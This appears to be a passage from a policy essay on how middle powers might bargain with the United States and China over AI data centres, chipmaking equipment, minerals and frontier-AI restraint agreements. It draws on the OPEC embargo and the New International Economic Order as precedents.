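When several states offer the same thing, the United States and China can play them against one another, because if one government holds out for better terms, its neighbour may accept less. Malaysia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all want data centres, many countries export useful minerals, and every member of the United Nations has a vote.

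Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers "compete with each other to be the most accommodating" when each negotiates alone with a dominant power (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). Middle powers are countries with substantial economies but far less influence than the United States or China.

### When a second state offers the same site

In an example with invented numbers, holder A wants one data centre site, which is worth 10 to it. Hosting would cost state X 2, perhaps in electricity and water that its own people could have used. If X has the only suitable site, the price will be between 2 and 10. If state Y offers an equally good site and hosting would cost it 3, X can't charge more than 3, because A would go to Y.

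Suppose holder B also wants a site and values it at 8. With two sites for two holders, each host can again hope for as much as 8. But if state Z offers a third site at a cost of 4, no host can charge more than 4.

| Sites on offer | Holders that want one | Price of a site |
|---|---|---|
| X | A | 2 to 10 |
| X | A and B | 8 to 10 |
| X and Y | A | 2 to 3 |
| X and Y | A and B | 3 to 8 |
| X, Y and Z | A and B | 3 to 4 |

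Rivalry between the holders therefore helps the hosts only while good sites are scarce. A second site also weakens a host that wants payment for keeping its site empty. In the earlier hosting example, A would pay up to 9 to keep B out. If B can go elsewhere, A gains nothing by paying only one state. To keep B out, A would have to pay every possible host, and 9 divided among ten states is less than 1 each.

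### What makes a state hard to replace

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht 2026) argues that the most useful positions are those that the great powers can neither copy quickly nor work around. Its main example is ASML, whose lithography machines the United States could not quickly build itself. Every factory that makes advanced chips also needs ASML's continuing help, so customers still depend on the company after they buy a machine.

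Training data is a weaker asset because a company that has copied it has no reason to pay again. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that India could lose its leverage if it sold its large stores of professional services data piece by piece.

An ordinary data centre site needs land, electricity, cooling and a good network connection, which dozens of countries can provide. Cheap electricity gives the Gulf states an advantage over Germany and Britain, where energy is expensive and residents often oppose large projects, but little advantage over each other. A host's bargaining position improves once a company has built there, because the company can't move the building. This improvement is limited, though, because the chips are the most expensive part and need replacing every few years.

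| What a state offers | Who else could provide it | What happens after the first sale |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's most advanced machines | Nobody at present | Buyers still need servicing, parts and newer machines |
| Minerals | Depends on the mineral, and new mines take years | Buyers need regular deliveries but can build stockpiles |
| Training data | Often other owners of similar data | Buyers keep a copy |
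| An ordinary data centre site | Many countries | The building stays, but its owner can invest elsewhere next time |
| A vote or signature | Almost any state | The state has little left to withhold on that issue |

Even with ASML, the Netherlands cannot play the United States and China against each other. China would pay a great deal for the company's most advanced chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, after American pressure. The machines contain American components, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for defence. The Dutch government can ask the United States for something in return for its cooperation, but it can't easily threaten to supply China instead.

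### Bargaining as a group

Competing states can try to negotiate together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips if they all withheld their equipment, materials, memory and manufacturing. Mineral exporters could restrict supplies, and hosts could agree on a minimum price. Large markets could delay AI products through regulation, reducing the revenue that funds new models. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht lists regulation and limits on ASML's exports among the levers of middle powers that AI has left behind, though he doubts that using ASML would serve the strategic interests of the Netherlands or the EU.

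Such agreements are hard to keep. Suppose X and Y agree that X will host A's data centre for 9 and split the profit equally. X has 7 left after its costs, so each state gets 3.5. A then privately offers Y 7 to host instead. Y would keep 4 after its own costs, and A would save 2, so both gain if Y breaks the agreement.

A group that withholds its signatures has a similar problem. Suppose a treaty needs six of ten states to sign, and signing costs each state 1. If all ten refuse, the holders will eventually pay each of them 5. But suppose the holders offer 2 to each of the first six states to sign and nothing to the others. A state that trusts the group should wait for the 5, while one that expects six others to sign should hurry to be among the first six. If enough states fear being left out, the holders pay 12 instead of 50.

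The holders can also treat members differently without paying them anything. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers for chip purchases and put some EU members in a lower tier than others. This threatened joint European projects, yet the affected governments showed little public reaction, according to Leicht. He considers the UAE the only middle power that bargained seriously, using its money and energy to get the rules changed. The State Department's draft letter to 35 states would have worked the same way, since each state would have had to decide without knowing what the others would do.

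Negotiating over restraint can create the opposite temptation, to settle last. A company needs only one site, but a halt works only if every state that could build or host frontier AI stops, so a promise from Japan can't replace one from France. Suppose the holders together gain 10 if states X and Y both abstain and nothing if only one does, while abstaining costs each state 3. If the holders have already paid X 4, Y can demand almost 10, because the holders gain nothing without Y. If the holders instead agree to pay X only if Y signs, Y can demand no more than 6, because the holders would still owe X 4.

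The few states that could reach the AI frontier compete with each other less than ordinary hosts do. Small states are in a weaker position because a treaty can usually come into force without any one of them. The eight non-aligned states in the nuclear talks had agreed on joint demands, but even they did not hold out together when the treaty opened for signature.

### Oil producers in the 1970s

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the best-known example of weaker states raising a price together. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut output and banned oil exports to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. By January 1974, the price of oil had quadrupled (Dietrich 2015, *Demagoguery in the United Nations*).

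OPEC's members produced more than half of the world's oil. Cars, ships and power stations could not switch to another fuel within months, so a small cut in supply raised the price sharply. Members could sell less and still earn more, so at first they had little reason to abandon the cuts. Not every member had to take part. Iran stayed out of the embargo and still benefited from the higher price.

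The New Republic reported that Treasury Secretary William Simon and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked OPEC's leaders to lower prices, but the organisation approved two more increases after the embargo ended. The main industrial importers also had trouble staying together. They formed their own group, the International Energy Agency, in 1974, but according to Resources, France stayed out.

OPEC's success didn't last, because high prices encouraged drilling in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico and led importers to use less oil. Saudi Arabia cut its production by about two-thirds between 1980 and 1985 to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. It then abandoned the cuts, and the price collapsed in 1986.

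### The New International Economic Order

Many developing countries hoped to repeat OPEC's success with their own exports. In May 1974, the UN General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, with better prices for raw materials, easier access to technology and more influence for poor countries in international finance. Algeria's president, Houari Boumediène, was one of its leading advocates.

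Expensive oil hurt most of these countries and could easily have split the alliance at once. But most oil-importing developing countries supported the producers, according to the State Department's *Airgram A–4568 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* (1974). Several proposed similar groups for other commodities, although there was significant dissent. In return, OPEC said in March 1975 that any conference with the industrial countries had to cover raw materials as well as energy, the State Department recorded. Sellers of copper or cocoa might then benefit from the fear of expensive oil.

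Kissinger wanted to prevent this. On 18 June 1975, he told his staff that American strategy must be to keep the industrial powers together and "to split the Third World", according to another State Department note. He thought practical measures that gave individual countries "a tangible stake" could stop them from forming a bloc. That September, the United States proposed a series of measures at the UN, including finance for countries whose export earnings fell.

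Washington conceded little on prices. That August, an official task force recommended discussing commodity agreements case by case. It opposed both agreements covering many commodities and indexation, which would have tied the price of raw materials to the price of other goods. Separate talks on tin and cocoa would leave each group of exporters with only its own leverage.

By November 1976, the United States had concluded that no package acceptable to the industrial countries would persuade OPEC to avoid a large price rise. A letter in Dodis (1976), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents, adds that Washington thought it dangerous to strengthen the link between OPEC and the poorest countries. If concessions to poor countries would not prevent a large oil price rise, the United States had less reason to make them.

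The poor countries got a Common Fund for Commodities, but it was much smaller than they wanted and its founding agreement took effect only in 1989. American tactics probably contributed to this failure, but most commodities also lacked oil's advantages. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire cut copper exports in 1974 and 1975, yet prices stayed low because demand had fallen and buyers could use scrap or other suppliers. Jamaica earned much more from bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, after raising taxes on it in 1974, but the aluminium companies then expanded in Australia, Guinea and Brazil.

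### Whether an AI coalition could hold

Suppliers of chipmaking equipment resemble the oil producers of 1973, since they are few and their customers can't replace them quickly. Data centre hosts are more like the copper exporters. The equipment suppliers mostly depend on American protection, but this alone doesn't rule out a coalition. Saudi Arabia was also close to Washington when it joined the embargo. The greater obstacle is that chipmaking supply chains cross borders. ASML needs American parts, whereas Saudi Arabia could pump oil without American approval of each shipment.

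Carney wants middle powers to act together instead of competing for favour. He supports buyers' clubs for critical minerals, and cooperation on AI among democracies so that they don't have to choose between dominant powers and giant cloud companies. In the same speech, however, he announced that Canada had just concluded its own strategic partnerships with China and Qatar, which suggests that even an advocate of joint bargaining has reasons to make separate deals.

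Critics at the Lowy Institute think middle powers would disagree about how closely to work with the United States and China. Canada can move towards China more easily because it is far from China, while Australia, Singapore and much of Europe would reach their own conclusions. The critics also object that Carney's vision leaves out the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

A coalition that withholds nothing from the United States or China could still make it easier for its members to refuse a poor offer from either, by giving them a decent alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others have enough money, talent and industrial data between them to keep some technological independence. It recommends binding agreements to buy from each other's companies, which would give those companies reliable customers.

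Third states have made less progress on joint regulation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that many of the jurisdictions' rules covered similar subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models. The paper also reports that researchers disagree about how much such rules could pressure AI companies. Some think a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents. Others argue that some European safety measures apply to the model itself, so companies will adopt them worldwide to avoid making separate versions.

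### Rival strategies for middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share resources and bargaining with other states, or hedge by combining technology from several countries. Chatham House sees costs in all of them:

- A specialist has to predict which part of the supply chain will matter, and a foreign company may buy it, as Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
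- An aligned state bets that its patron will remain willing and able to provide access.
- A group that shares needs common threats, mutual trust and a way to discipline its members.
- A hedging state needs skilled engineers to combine the different systems, and may arouse suspicion among all its suppliers.

Chatham House describes the UAE as aligning from a position of strength. Winter-Levy and Leicht see more danger in depending on Washington or Beijing. They calculate that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power and employ 70 per cent of the top machine learning researchers. They also note that in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over an unrelated dispute about food safety standards.

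Winter-Levy and Leicht say that AI capabilities can't be stockpiled, though this doesn't apply to open-weight models. They advise middle powers to protect their access to imported frontier AI above all, and then to develop something the great powers need, such as chipmaking equipment or advanced robotics. They think a state can also use its market to get good terms from both powers, and give Malaysia as an example. But Malaysia's withdrawn Huawei project shows how quickly one power can block the other's offer.

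In his 2025 essay on neutrality, Leicht argued that third states' room to play the United States and China against each other depends on how the two treat AI. If they sell it like oil, middle powers can balance between them, but if they restrict it for security reasons, each middle power has to pick a patron and prove itself useful and trustworthy. A restraint agreement would be closer to the second case, and harder for third states because the two patrons would be working together. Third states might therefore lose much of their freedom to balance just when the United States and China asked them for restraint.

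Liu, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, is more hopeful about small coalitions of states with different strengths. In the supply chain for chips that use light, for example, companies from France, Israel, Sweden and the United States each provide different components. Such a group is harder to break up than a group of similar hosts, because a holder that buys off one supplier still needs the others. But Liu's example includes an American company, so using that coalition against Washington would be awkward.

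Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, finds an advantage in uncertainty itself. Governments can't easily see how a rival's AI works or verify its promises, so they rely more on audits and certificates. "Technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both powers, can help to provide these or write the rules for them. Tran studies how three states use their position:

- South Korea delays choosing. It obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep using American equipment in their Chinese factories after the export controls of 2022 and 2023. By mid-2025, Washington was considering withdrawing them.
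- Singapore works with different powers on different subjects. It offers audit and certification rules that fit several countries' systems, though Hong Kong and Dubai could replace it as a hub.
- India tries to change what the debate is about. When it hosted the G20 in 2023, it promoted "AI for All" and moved the discussion towards development.

The South Korean case is the strongest, because the United States made a real concession. Tran attributes South Korea's leverage partly to the fact that the United States feared pushing it towards China. The United States may also have wanted to protect an ally's companies and the supply of memory chips. India's influence over the wording of declarations is weaker evidence, since it doesn't show that either power gave India anything. Tran acknowledges that the paper does not offer a full causal theory.

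None of these works is about an agreement to limit frontier AI, but each implies something about the terms that third states could get:

| Position | Main source of leverage | Likely terms for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | A speciality, valuable resources or a disciplined group | Guaranteed access for states with one of these, and little for others |
| Winter-Levy and Leicht | Something the holders can't replace | Most states accept continued access to AI, and a few get more |
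| Liu | Suppliers that need one another | A joint role for the suppliers in running the agreement |
| Tran | Technical skill and the trust of both holders | A role in inspections or in writing the rules |

Winter-Levy and Leicht's prediction best fits the AI deals of 2025 and 2026, because those deals have mainly concerned access to American chips. Liu's prediction would require suppliers to act together in a way they haven't yet tried. Tran's prediction would require the holders to trust someone else's inspectors, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft assigns much of the inspection work to Americans and Chinese.

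Low-income countries have particularly little leverage, as Leicht acknowledges, and few have the money or specialised industries that these strategies require. Their best chance may be to join a stronger group's demands, as poorer oil importers did in 1974. They would need that group to keep insisting on their terms after it had secured its own.
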